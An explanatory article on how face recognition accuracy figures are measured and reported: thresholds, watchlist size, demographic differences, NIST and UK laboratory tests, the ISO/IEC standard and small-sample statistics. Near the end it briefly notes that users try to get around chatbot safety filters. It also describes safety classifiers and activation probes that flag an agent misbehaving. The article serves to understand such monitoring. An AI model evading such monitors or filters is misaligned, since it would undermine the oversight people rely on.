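A strict threshold can therefore produce an impressive false alert rate while making the system miss more wanted people, and those misses never appear in the statistics. The Western Australian Police Force used a "conservative" threshold to minimise incorrect alerts, which seems to have worked, since there were only nine. But the system could have produced nine false alerts whether it found 90% of the wanted people who walked past or 30%.

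To count misses, testers need people in the crowd who they know are on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory used video of 401 volunteers who had mingled with the public at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer was asked to walk past the cameras ten times, and staff scanned the volunteer's badge to log each walk. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, to count misses, and again without them, to count false alerts. At a threshold of 55 (out of 100), which Essex has used in all its deployments, the software recognised the volunteers on 89.3% of their walks.

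A University of Cambridge team got a much lower identification rate by sending 188 actors past police cameras in Chelmsford, a test Wilding and Booth describe in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the same threshold, the system identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. The roughly 350 correct alerts in Essex would imply about 40 missed people at the laboratory's rate and about 340 at the Cambridge rate. The published count of false alerts would be four in either case.

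Essex Police had its first false alert in October 2024, during a deployment in Southend that also produced four correct alerts. The force then reran the recorded footage at a lower threshold of 40. According to Jennings, the software flagged the same five people and four more, who appeared to be on the watchlist, though the comparison was not conclusive. If they were, the operational threshold had missed at least half of the wanted people who passed the cameras that day, and the lower threshold would have flagged those four without adding any false alerts.

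Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026, after a pause to study the test results. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* covers a company announcement that reported 173 alerts from 353,000 faces, none of them false. The rate of alerts per face was more than three times what it was before the pause. Corsight had meanwhile changed its software, but the force may also have used longer watchlists or chosen places where more wanted people pass, and the counts don't show how much each contributed. Only 143 of the alerts led to an intervention, so the claim of no false matches probably rests partly on officers' judgment of the pictures.

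### Would a lower threshold be worth it?

The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, considered whether Essex should lower its threshold from 55 to 51. Essex Police report his advice that a 1.7% gain in identifications is "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% rise in false alarms. The 1.7% applies only to the few hundred wanted people who walk past, so the 0.23%, which applies to everybody else, can affect more people.

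The 0.23% also appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 photographs, whereas Essex uses about 2,000. The laboratory expects false alerts to fall in proportion to the size of the list, which would bring the increase down to about 0.0026%, or about 66 extra false alerts over the 2.6 million faces in the later Essex total. The force would find between 7 and 12 more wanted people, depending on which estimate of misses is right. For each of them, it would stop, or at least look again at, six to ten innocent people.

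That estimate is probably too pessimistic for Essex. The same method predicts about 49 false alerts at the existing threshold, but the force recorded four. The crowds in Essex may differ from the laboratory's volunteers, the cameras may count one person as several faces, and officers may have accepted some false alerts as true. If the actual rate is about a twelfth of the predicted rate, lowering the threshold would add 5 or 6 false alerts and find 7 to 12 more people, which many police forces would consider worthwhile.

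## How do the people and images tested shape the figure?

The laboratory's method may have predicted twelve times too many false alerts for Essex because its volunteers were unlike the crowds there. Every error rate depends on the people and photographs in the test that produced it. Many of the figures that face recognition companies quote come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them all on the same collections of mugshots, webcam pictures, and visa and border photographs.

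### What NIST measures

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) writes the miss rate of a one-to-many search, or false negative identification rate, as FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people in the database, R is the number of candidates examined, and T is the threshold. A mated search, in which the person is in the database, counts as a miss if that person is not among the top R candidates or scores below T. FNIR is therefore 100% minus the true positive identification rate (TPIR). The false positive rate, FPIR(N, T), has no R because a single candidate above the threshold makes a non-mated search, in which the person is not in the database, a false positive.

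Suppose a search returns a stranger with a score of 91, the right person with 88 and another stranger with 70 (the scores are invented). With R = 1 and no threshold, the search is a miss because a stranger came first. With R = 50, it is a success with no threshold or a threshold of 80, but a miss with a threshold of 90.

NIST calls searches with T = 0 "investigation", as when a detective looks through a list of candidates, and searches with T above 0 "identification", as at a border gate. Score scales differ between developers, so testers who compare products fix the FPIR, find the threshold at which each algorithm reaches it, and compare the miss rates at those thresholds. In a 2025 talk hosted by NIST, the US vendor ROC compared the ten best mugshot algorithms this way at an FPIR of 0.003, or three false positives per thousand non-mated searches.

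Which company ranks first depends on the type of photograph and the size of the database. In January 2024 the Japanese company NEC came first for mugshots searched against a database of 12 million, scoring 99.88%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. But the Chinese company CloudWalk led for faces in profile and border photographs, and SenseTime, also Chinese, led for mugshots searched against a database of a different size.

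The leaders have since changed. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had taken first place in all the mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people, and in the test that matches visa photographs to border photographs. By then the gaps between vendors were narrowing (Singal, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose rapidly up the rankings (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, 2026). Since October, NIST has required new participants to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one tests before entering the one-to-many evaluation (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026).

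### From a miss rate to a headline

In July 2024 NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.001. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives both rates, then concludes that NEC's systems "correctly identified individuals 99.85 percent of the time". That figure is 100% minus the miss rate, so it applies only to people who are in the database. Anyone who repeats it alone leaves out the FPIR, the size of the database and the kind of photographs. Suppose an airport runs 100,000 searches and 100 of the travellers are in the database. At these rates the software would find all or nearly all of the 100, but it would also flag about 100 other people, so about half of its matches would be wrong.

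Restating a figure can also change what it refers to. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that Idemia "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces". The 12 million appears to be the size of the database. The percentage is a share of the searches, so it doesn't mean the software recognised nearly 12 million people.

Companies often prefer rankings to rates. ROC (2025) called itself the "#2 Western Provider" for one-to-many identification, a ranking that excludes CloudWalk and SenseTime. Innovatrics compared its miss rates with those of "selected" vendors, and counted a search as successful only if the right person was the top result. That is a demanding standard for searches where the person is in the database, but the comparison includes no false positive rate.

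Idemia announced in August 2026 that it had reduced identification errors in the visa and border test by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The announcement includes no error rates, and it doesn't state the threshold or which kind of error was reduced. A drop from 10% to 6% and a drop from 0.10% to 0.06% are both 40% reductions, but only the first would make much difference to a traveller.

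Researchers at Georgetown Law reported in 2016 that FaceFirst, a US vendor, advertised accuracy above 95%, but its contract with the San Diego Association of Governments disclaimed liability for falling short of that figure. Even without the disclaimer, the association would have struggled to show that the software had fallen short, because "above 95%" doesn't specify the photographs, the database, the threshold or the kind of error.

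### The same software with a longer watchlist

The National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's NeoFace software for the police in London and South Wales, using the same volunteers and street videos that it later used for Corsight. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that, in live use at the default threshold of 0.6, about 1 passer-by in 6,000 would trigger a false alert with 10,000 photographs on the watchlist, and about 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 photographs. In both cases, the software found 89% of the people it should have found.

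The tenfold difference comes from the rule for repeated chances, 1 − (1 − p)^n, with p as the chance of a false match per comparison and n as the length of the watchlist. When n × p is small, the result is very close to n × p, so a watchlist ten times as long produces ten times as many false alerts. The two published rates imply that p is about 1 in 60 million. Longer lists would then give these results:

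| Photographs on the watchlist | n × p | 1 − (1 − p)^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0017% | 0.0017% |
| 10,000 | 0.017% | 0.017% |
| 178,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 19 million | 32% | 27% |

The last row is for a list the size of the UK's Police National Database, where the shortcut starts to fail. The miss rate hardly depends on the length of the list, because an extra photograph can cause a miss only by scoring higher than the correct one.

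The laboratory tested 405 volunteers against a watchlist of about 178,000 photographs, to produce enough false alerts to study, and scaled the result down to get the rate of 1 in 60,000. At the default threshold, the false alerts came from only seven of the volunteers. In the tests on still photographs, one volunteer had high-scoring matches with five different strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why. The overall rate can therefore hide large differences between people. Most may have almost no risk of a false alert, while a few could trigger one on many of their trips to the shops.

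Comparisons between products are misleading if the reader ignores the size of the watchlist. An earlier version of NeoFace produced a false alert for about 1 person in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 photographs. With 3,000 photographs, the newer version would produce a false alert for about 1 person in 20,000, which is 20 times better. Comparing the earlier figure with the 1 in 6,000 shows only a sixfold improvement, because the 1 in 6,000 came from a larger watchlist. The newer version also found more of the people on the list, 89% compared with 72%.

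In the test that the National Physical Laboratory published in 2026, Corsight's false alert rate was 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. NEC's rate was almost the same, at 1 in 6,000, but with a watchlist of 10,000. Scaled to 10,000, Corsight's rate becomes about 1 in 10,000, roughly 40% lower than NEC's, and both products found 89% of the volunteers. Since only three volunteers triggered Corsight's false alerts and seven triggered NEC's, chance could explain the difference.

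### Good photographs and bad ones

The NEC test also shows how much depends on the images. When the laboratory searched with still photographs, the software put the right person first every time. On video, it recognised the same volunteers on 89% of their walks. Nearly all of that gap comes from the images rather than the threshold. The photograph searches had no threshold and the video searches used 0.6, but Mansfield calculated that even at a stricter threshold of 0.66, the software would have missed 5 of about 1,140 phone photographs, or 0.4%, compared with 11% on video. On the street, the camera has to capture a moving face, often with other people in front of it.

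NIST's results vary in the same way. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate on posed photographs, but none were on unposed ones. Some searches fail even with mugshots, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributes these failures to ageing, injuries and poor images.

Testers often have good reasons to remove difficult images, but doing so can improve the figure. After NIST changed how it handled stray and profile images in its tests, every algorithm's miss rate fell, although no algorithm had improved. In the UK laboratory's tests, photographers replaced phone pictures that were blurred or showed the volunteer with closed eyes. A police officer photographing someone in the street can also retake a bad picture, but a detective with a blurred still from a security camera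 can't. Mansfield also left out pictures of people wearing face masks.

Photographs that the software can't process are easily left out of the count. In the Cognitec test, the laboratory counted one such photograph as a miss. In the NEC test, the software rejected about 2,000 of the 180,000 custody photographs intended for the watchlist, some because they showed the face from the side, and the laboratory left them out. These were pictures of strangers, so omitting them did not raise the share of volunteers found. On a real watchlist, though, the cameras can't find a person whose photograph was rejected. If the software rejected the same 1.1% of a police force's watchlist, it would find 88% of the people on the original list rather than 89%.

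ROC argues that a bad photograph on which all the best algorithms fail may never be matched. It asks whether NIST should drop such images or give vendors credit for flagging them. Credit for flagging would suit a border post, where an officer can take another picture, but for a police force with only one image of a suspect, a rejected photograph is as useless as a missed match. Hopeless images are also hard to identify automatically. In tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, poor quality scores didn't always predict a failed match, according to Singal's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (2026).

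### Who is in the test

In December 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences that covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most algorithms performed differently for different groups. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. A miss depends mostly on the two photos of one person, and anyone's photo can be badly lit. False positives depend on the similarity scores between photos of different people, which are higher in some groups, as they were with Cognitec's software.

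An overall false positive rate therefore depends heavily on who was tested. Suppose an algorithm has a false positive rate of 0.01% for one group and 1% for another. The overall rate is 0.11% when the second group supplies a tenth of the searches and 0.51% when it supplies half, a nearly fivefold rise with no change to the software. If the miss rates for the two groups were 0.2% and 0.3%, the same change in the mix would raise the overall miss rate only from 0.21% to 0.25%.

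The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, written for the companies that sell such systems, responds that the main US government programmes use the most accurate technologies, and that accuracy should always be judged for a particular application. A hundredfold gap does matter less when both rates are tiny, but a long watchlist can turn a tiny false match rate per comparison into a large chance of a false alert. If the watchlist has 10,000 photographs, someone who isn't on it has a 0.1% chance of a false alert at a rate of 1 in 10 million, and a nearly 10% chance at 1 in 100,000. The gaps also persist, as Singal reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026).

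Differences in accuracy between groups can come from the test conditions as well as the software. Mansfield found that NEC's software recognised 83% of the under-20s on video and 90% of older volunteers. But all the under-18s had attended on the busiest day, when taller people often hid them from the camera, so the lower figure partly reflects their height and the crowding.

### What does "no significant variation" mean with 401 people?

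The UK laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm for still photographs and Corsight's for live video on the same 401 volunteers, and it found conditions under which each was equitable. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the software that is due to replace Cognitec's in UK police searches. The main results of the two tests were:

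| | Idemia | Corsight |
|---|---|---|
| Images searched | Sharp still photographs | Video of a busy street |
| Threshold | 3052 to 3981 | 55 |
| Photographs in the database | About 180,000 | 18,000 (scaled down from 180,000) |
| TPIR | 100% | 89% |
| FPIR | 0% | 1 in 5,700 |
| Volunteers with a false match | 0 | 3 |

With Idemia's software, every true match scored higher than every false one, so any threshold between 3052 and 3981 produced no errors, and every group had the same error rate, zero. On the same photographs, neither Cognitec's software nor NEC's had a threshold that avoided both kinds of error.

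The test found no errors among 401 people, but it could have missed differences between groups because it was small. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If the software confused 5% of Black women with someone else at these thresholds, a random sample of 60 would include none of those affected about one time in twenty. The sample can rule out a share much larger than 5%, but not a smaller one.

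To look for hidden differences, the laboratory moved the threshold until errors appeared. At a threshold of 2010, where the overall FPIR was 5%, the only significant variation was by age, with 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At 7727, where the software found 95% of the people in the database, it found 97.4% of Asian volunteers, 95.2% of White volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers, a significant difference. A police force has no reason to use either threshold with good photographs. With poor ones, some true matches could score below 3052, so the force might have to lower the threshold and would then face the same trade-off as with Cognitec's software.

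For Corsight at a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no significant variation in false alerts. The three volunteers with false alerts were an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. None was White, although White people made up more than two fifths of the volunteers. If the software picked three people at random from the Asian, Black and White volunteers, all three would be Asian or Black about 17% of the time, so chance is a reasonable explanation. But software that never produced a false alert for a White person could have given the same result, and with only three people affected, the test had almost no power to distinguish that pattern from chance.

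The laboratory also found no statistically significant variation in misses, but this doesn't mean that the differences were small. Corsight's software recognised Black men on 94% of their walks and White men on 86%, so it missed White men more than twice as often. The comparison included 51 Black men and 86 White men, too few for the laboratory to rule out chance.

When the threshold fell to 50, there were enough false alerts for the variation between groups to be significant. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at that threshold with a watchlist of 18,000, because the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people, the limit suggested in national police guidance. Reducing the watchlist to 1,800 would cut every group's false alert rate to about a tenth, which could bring that group under the limit. A police force could therefore make the same software pass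 by shortening its watchlist, without changing the ratio between the groups' rates.

### Do benchmarks predict what happens on the street?

Critics argue that a benchmark measures the wrong thing because the police will use the software on people who are not cooperating, in places not lit for photography. The University of Cambridge team's result supports them, since Corsight's software found only about half of the people on the watchlist in Chelmsford. The laboratory's videos were more realistic than those in most benchmarks, but staff had told the volunteers not to look down at their phones, and every day of filming was sunny. Even so, Corsight's TPIR varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups.

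Good benchmark results don't protect buyers from problems elsewhere. ID Tech Wire listed Cognitec among the vendors with "exceptional performances" in NIST's 2024 results. The following year, the Home Office published the test that revealed the bias in Cognitec's software. The police may have been using an older version than the one NIST tested. If so, the NIST ranking didn't apply to their software.

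Controlled tests are usually defended as a way to compare algorithms, which requires giving every algorithm the same images. Street trials differ in light, crowds and watchlists, so a vendor's better result may only reflect easier conditions. This is a good defence, and the UK laboratory's repeated use of the same volunteers shows the value of controlled testing. But the 2019 edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* also describes the results as a way to assess absolute capability, and NIST tells government agencies that its evaluations can help them decide "where and how" to deploy face recognition. To make those decisions, agencies need error rates that hold outside the test.

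The ranking of products can also change with the type of image. CloudWalk beat NEC on border photographs in January 2024 and lost to it on mugshots, so a buyer who used the mugshot results to choose between them for a border gate would have picked the weaker product. A buyer can reduce this risk by comparing products in the NIST category closest to the intended use, then running a trial with local cameras and a local watchlist.

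The buyer also cannot assume that real use will just be slightly worse than the benchmark. Corsight's software found fewer people in Chelmsford than the laboratory's test suggested, but it also produced fewer recorded false alerts in police use.

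## What do biometric testing standards require instead of one number?

A buyer can compare two test results only if both reports state the threshold and the size of the database and describe the people tested. Before 2000, biometric engineers had no common rules for writing such reports. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) describes two decades of "conflicting and contradictory testing protocols", in which even a single organisation might use a different method for each test.

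Two reports could also use the same basic term for opposite errors. When a system wrongly matched someone to another person's record, engineers who worked on door entry called the error a false acceptance, because it would let an impostor in. Engineers who worked on large databases often called it a false rejection. Someone applying for welfare, for example, claims not to be in the database already, so a wrong match makes the system reject a truthful claim.

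Mansfield, of the National Physical Laboratory, and Wayman, of San José State University, published the first issue of their guide in February 2000. They revised it after finding shortcomings during a trial of seven commercial products. Much of the guide's content reappears in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the current edition of an international standard first published in 2006. The terms are still easy to confuse. A note in the 2021 edition gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) as 1 minus the false positive identification rate (FPIR), when it should be 1 minus the miss rate.

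### Three kinds of test

The standard distinguishes three types of evaluation. In a technology evaluation, testers run software on a stored collection of samples that its developers have never seen. Every product gets the same images, and repeating the test gives the same result. NIST's vendor tests are technology evaluations. The UK laboratory's tests of live face recognition are too, strictly speaking, because staff ran the software on recordings.

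Even repeatable results apply only to the data that produced them. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield discuss a NIST test of four fingerprint programs on four databases in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*. One program did better on the first database than on the second, and another did better on the second, so nobody could have predicted even the direction of the change. One program's true accept rate averaged 99.12%, but Wayman and his colleagues call it "scientifically wrong" to report that as the program's rate. They would report a range of 98.45% to 99.55% across the databases tested, with a warning about labelling errors.

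Labeling errors can matter when software is very accurate. NIST once estimated that about 1 in 1,000 labels in government databases were wrong. If 1 in 1,000 supposedly matching pairs showed two different people, perfect software would appear to miss 0.1% of matches. That is close to the miss rates of 0.12% and 0.15% behind NEC's 2024 headlines, though NIST corrects its labels when it finds mistakes.

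A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including the camera, on recruited people in a setting that imitates real use. An operational evaluation tests the system where it is actually used, on whoever uses it or walks past. It is the most realistic type, but nobody can repeat it exactly, and the testers often don't know who the people were. The police totals from Essex and Western Australia are operational figures, which is why they contain no miss rate. The Cambridge team's test in Chelmsford had elements of both types, with actors walking past real police cameras.

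### What a test report must contain

Section 12 of the standard lists what testers have to report. Several of the results in earlier sections are hard to interpret without these details:

| Testers must report | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| The thresholds used in the test, and those recommended for real use if they differ | Amazon told police to use 99% after the ACLU had tested its default of 80% |
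| Who the test subjects were, how testers recruited them, whom they excluded and how well the group matched the intended users | Cognitec's software had very different false positive rates for different groups |
| The number of subjects, and of visits and attempts by each | The 3,914 non-mated searches in the Cognitec test came from 401 people |
| Any abnormal cases left out of the analysis | Mansfield left out pictures of people in face masks |
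| The number of people in the database | NEC's false alert rate rose tenfold with a watchlist ten times as long |
| The rates of failure to enrol and failure to acquire, or a statement that they are unknown | NEC's software rejected about 1% of the custody photographs |
| Both error rates, over the range of thresholds tested | The Home Office gave the public only the TPIR |

A failure to enrol occurs when the system cannot create a usable reference for a person, and a failure to acquire occurs when it cannot get a usable sample when that person later tries to use it. Leaving out either would let a vendor improve its error rates by rejecting difficult faces. Testers who delete individual scores should fully document the deletions, and the standard warns that deleting scores "will lead to external criticism of the test results".

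For one-to-many searches, testers report the FPIR and the miss rate at each threshold and candidate-list length they tried. If the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, the standard calls the FPIR "not a meaningful metric", because it would be 100% for any product. Testers who extrapolate to a larger database have to report the model they used. The usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes the software makes n independent comparisons. Some products use faster search methods, and their FPIR can stay the same while the miss rate rises as the database grows.

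A detection error trade-off (DET) curve usually leaves out the thresholds, which can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the software has almost the same curve for men and women, but a threshold of 0.80 gives a false-positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1% on one curve and 10% on the other. Someone looking only at the curves would think the software treats both sexes alike, but that would be true only if its owner set a separate threshold for each. The standard suggests drawing lines between the points on the two curves that share a threshold, but doesn't require it. This part of the standard also doesn't require separate error rates for different groups.

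### Two systems with the same summary

The 2021 edition deprecates three single-number summaries:

- The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false positive rate.
- The half total error rate is the average of the two rates at a chosen threshold.
- The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, covers all thresholds at once.

The standard gives no reason for rejecting them, but an invented example shows what can go wrong:

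| False positive rate | Misses by system A | Misses by system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 60% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Both systems have an equal error rate of 5%, so their half total error rate at that threshold is also 5%. Their AUROC is the same too, at about 0.986. If system A needs a false positive rate of 30% to cut its misses to 1%, and 60% to cut them to 0.1%, its curve is the mirror image of system B's, with the two kinds of error swapped.

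A police force scanning 10,000 passers-by, ten of them wanted, might accept about ten false alerts, which is a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, system A would find eight of the ten wanted people and system B only four. But a team searching a large image archive for a missing child, with plenty of staff to check the results, might accept a false positive rate of 10%. System B would then miss 1% of the pictures of the child and system A more than 4%. Which system is better depends on the threshold, and none of the three summaries would help the buyer choose.

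The equal error rate and the AUROC are more reliable summaries when one system's curve lies below the other's everywhere, because the better system then has the better value on both. But readers need to see the curves to know whether they cross.

The standard still allows an overall figure on two conditions. Its derivation must be relevant to the system's actual use, taking account of factors such as the costs of errors and the level of security required, and the testers must report how they derived it. An expected cost could meet both. With b for the base rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

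cost per case = b × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × FPR × cost of a false positive

Suppose a miss counts 20 times as much as a false positive. With ten wanted people among 10,000, system A does best at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where ten false positives and two misses total about 50 units. System B's lowest total at the thresholds in the table is about 130. If a miss counts 5,000 times as much, system B has the lower total, about 1,500 units against 3,000, at a false positive rate of 10% against 5% for system A. People will disagree about how bad a missed suspect or a wrongful stop is. The formula can't settle that, but it makes the disagreement explicit, whereas the half total error rate gives the two error rates equal weight without mentioning how bad each error is.

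### The rules of 3 and 30

Small tests can produce impressive error rates by luck. The rule of 3 covers tests with no errors. With a true error rate of p, n independent trials produce no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a test would finish without errors less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Iyer, a statistician at NIST (2015), gives the example of 1,000 searches with no false matches, where the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 independent searches with no false matches. The shortcut is less accurate for very small tests. For ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 26%.

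The rule of 30 covers tests that do find errors. With at least 30 errors, testers can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. For example, 30 misses in 3,000 independent trials give an observed rate of 1% and suggest a true rate between 0.7% and 1.3%. The rule works because a count of rare, independent errors typically varies by about its square root. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, or 18% of 30, and a 90% interval extends about 1.6 times that far in each direction, or about 30%.

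Iyer warns against reading this as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because testers would not know in advance how many trials they need. They should instead plan the number of trials from the error rate they expect. An expected rate of 0.1% requires 30,000 trials, which would take 60,000 volunteers if every trial needed a new pair of people.

Most false alert counts from police deployments are much too small for this precision. Even an interval of ±50% requires 11 errors, and the published totals are four false alerts in Essex and nine in Western Australia. The rates are clearly low, but comparisons between the two forces are unreliable.

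### No false alerts at Holyhead

In November 2025 Immigration Enforcement, part of the UK Home Office, tried live face recognition on passengers arriving at the Welsh port of Holyhead. The official table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), lists eight deployments with watchlists of 1,942 to 4,868 people. The cameras captured 7,512 faces and the software produced two alerts, both correct. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* called the absence of false alerts more important than the single arrest.

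If the faces were independent, the rule of 3 would give an upper bound on the false alert rate of 3/7,512, or about 0.04% (1 in 2,500). That is well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that Immigration Enforcement (2026) has set for itself. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a trial of this size would produce no false alerts only about once in 1,800 attempts.

The result is weaker evidence for the chosen threshold of 0.64. The UK laboratory also measured a false alert rate for the trial's NEC software at 0.60. Scaled to the shorter Holyhead watchlists, that rate gives an expected total of about half a false alert over the whole trial, so even the more lenient threshold would have produced no false alerts about 60% of the time.

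A London trial provides stronger evidence of a low false match rate, even though it produced a false match. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match among more than 500,000 faces scanned by rail police. With one error, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, which gives an upper bound of roughly 0.001%, about 40 times lower than the bound from Holyhead.

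But the Holyhead table counts faces rather than people. Some lorry drivers may have crossed more than once, and a system with two cameras may count the same passenger twice. If someone looks like nobody on the watchlist, a second picture of them will almost certainly produce no alert either, so it adds little information. If the 7,512 faces belonged to 2,500 people seen three times each, and each person always got the same result, the trial would contain only 2,500 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 0.12%, above the agency's limit.

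People also differ greatly in how often they cause errors. Biometric engineers use "goats" for people whom a system often fails to recognise, "lambs" for people whose stored references attract many false matches, and "wolves" for people whose own samples often match someone else's reference. A test with few people may contain no wolves, however many pictures the testers take of each person. The upper bound of 0.08% for the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.90 depends on the searches being independent. If each of the 401 volunteers got the same result every time, the bound would be 0.75%. The correct bound is probably between the two, because different photographs of one person produce different scores.

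The standard lets testers use several pictures per person, since discarding the extras would waste data, and describes ways to allow for the repetition, including the bootstrap. In this method, a computer draws a new test group at random from the original subjects, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and then draws from their attempts and the references. It calculates the error rate, repeats the process at least 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing people first keeps all the pictures of a wolf from counting as independent evidence. The method doesn't help with the Holyhead trial, which had no false alerts, because every new sample drawn from it would have none either.

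The Holyhead table has no miss rate either. Immigration Enforcement's policy quotes the UK laboratory's recognition rate of 89%, but that rate applies at a threshold of 0.60. At the stricter threshold of 0.64, which the agency chose, the rate can only be the same or lower. The agency chose 0.64 partly because the laboratory had found no false positives there, so the false positive rate was the same for every group.

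In February 2026 the agency returned to Holyhead for three days with a watchlist of 6,535 and got no alerts, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. An academic quoted in the article takes this to show that face recognition doesn't work reliably in real conditions. But the result is equally consistent with no wanted person having travelled on those days, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without a miss rate.

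### Pass or fail at a fixed rate

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes sign-in without passwords, offers a certificate to phone buyers, who are unlikely to study DET curves. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019) requires an accredited laboratory to test one-to-one recognition at a single threshold, which the vendor chooses and cannot change during the test. The system must let in fewer than 1 in 10,000 impostors (the false accept rate) and turn away fewer than 3 in 100 rightful users (the false reject rate).

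Testers count errors per transaction, which may include up to five attempts. If any attempt by an impostor succeeds, the transaction is a false accept. If the system rejects a rightful user on every attempt, or can't get a usable sample, the transaction is a false reject. Allowing more attempts therefore makes the false reject limit easier to meet and the false accept limit harder to meet.

Both limits apply to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval rather than to the observed rate, so a small test makes a product harder to certify. Under the UK laboratory's criterion for equitability, a small test makes it easier for a product to pass. A 2017 draft of the FIDO requirements set a minimum of 245 test subjects. They form 29,890 pairs, almost the 30,000 needed under the rule of 3 for an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The pairs aren't independent, since each subject belongs to 244 of them. For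 fingerprints, up to four fingers of one person can also count as separate subjects.

A certificate gives buyers limits on both kinds of error at the same threshold, which most vendor headlines don't. But it doesn't show how the product would perform at another threshold, or whether it passed narrowly or easily. Vendors can claim a lower false accept rate, down to 1 in 100,000, if they supply their own data and the laboratory finds it consistent with the independent test. The overall limits can also hide a high error rate in one group. If a system wrongly rejected 15% of users in a group that made up a tenth of the test, and 1% of everyone else, its overall false reject rate would be 2.4%, which would pass in a large enough test.

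A pass also applies only to one-to-one recognition. If a system makes one false accept per 10,000 comparisons and the comparisons are independent, searching a 10,000-person watchlist would wrongly flag 63% of people who are not on it.

### What the standard leaves out

The international standard requires testers to estimate the uncertainty in their results but not to report it. A laboratory could find that its error-free result is compatible with an error rate of 1%, leave that out of the report and still conform. This seems a serious weakness, since readers can't always calculate the uncertainty themselves. They would need to know how the errors were spread across people, not just the total number.

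The standard does not cover deliberate attacks, according to ISO/IEC's summary. The false accept rate refers to strangers who present their own face or finger without trying to deceive the system. Someone with a mask or a copied fingerprint may be accepted far more often. The FIDO Alliance tests such attacks separately, and a 2018 revision of its requirements allowed most types of fake to succeed in up to 20% of attempts and the rest in up to 50%. A phone could therefore stop all but 1 in 10,000 casual impostors and still let in one in five attackers with a good fake. The same gap would matter for a chatbot's safety filter, because some users will try hard to get around it.

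The standard is also voluntary and covers only tests, so a company can publish a complete report and then put one flattering rate in its press release. Wayman and colleagues noted in 2010 that even the NIST group behind the main US biometric tests did not report its results in a form that complied with the standard. A buyer can require compliance in a contract, and an agency can write its own rules. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Immigration Enforcement's rules include accuracy thresholds.

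Members of the public must buy a copy of the standard, for 204 Swiss francs, to check a report against it. ISO/IEC has marked the 2021 edition for revision and is already selling a draft of the next one.

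## Do AI safety classifiers look better on average than at the threshold where they are used?

The biometric standard doesn't apply to AI safety classifiers, but they also produce a score and compare it with a threshold. AI companies use them to flag dangerous requests from users, harmful answers from a model, and signs that an AI agent is doing something it shouldn't. Some are language models that read the text and decide whether it is safe. Others, called probes, use the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and they can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

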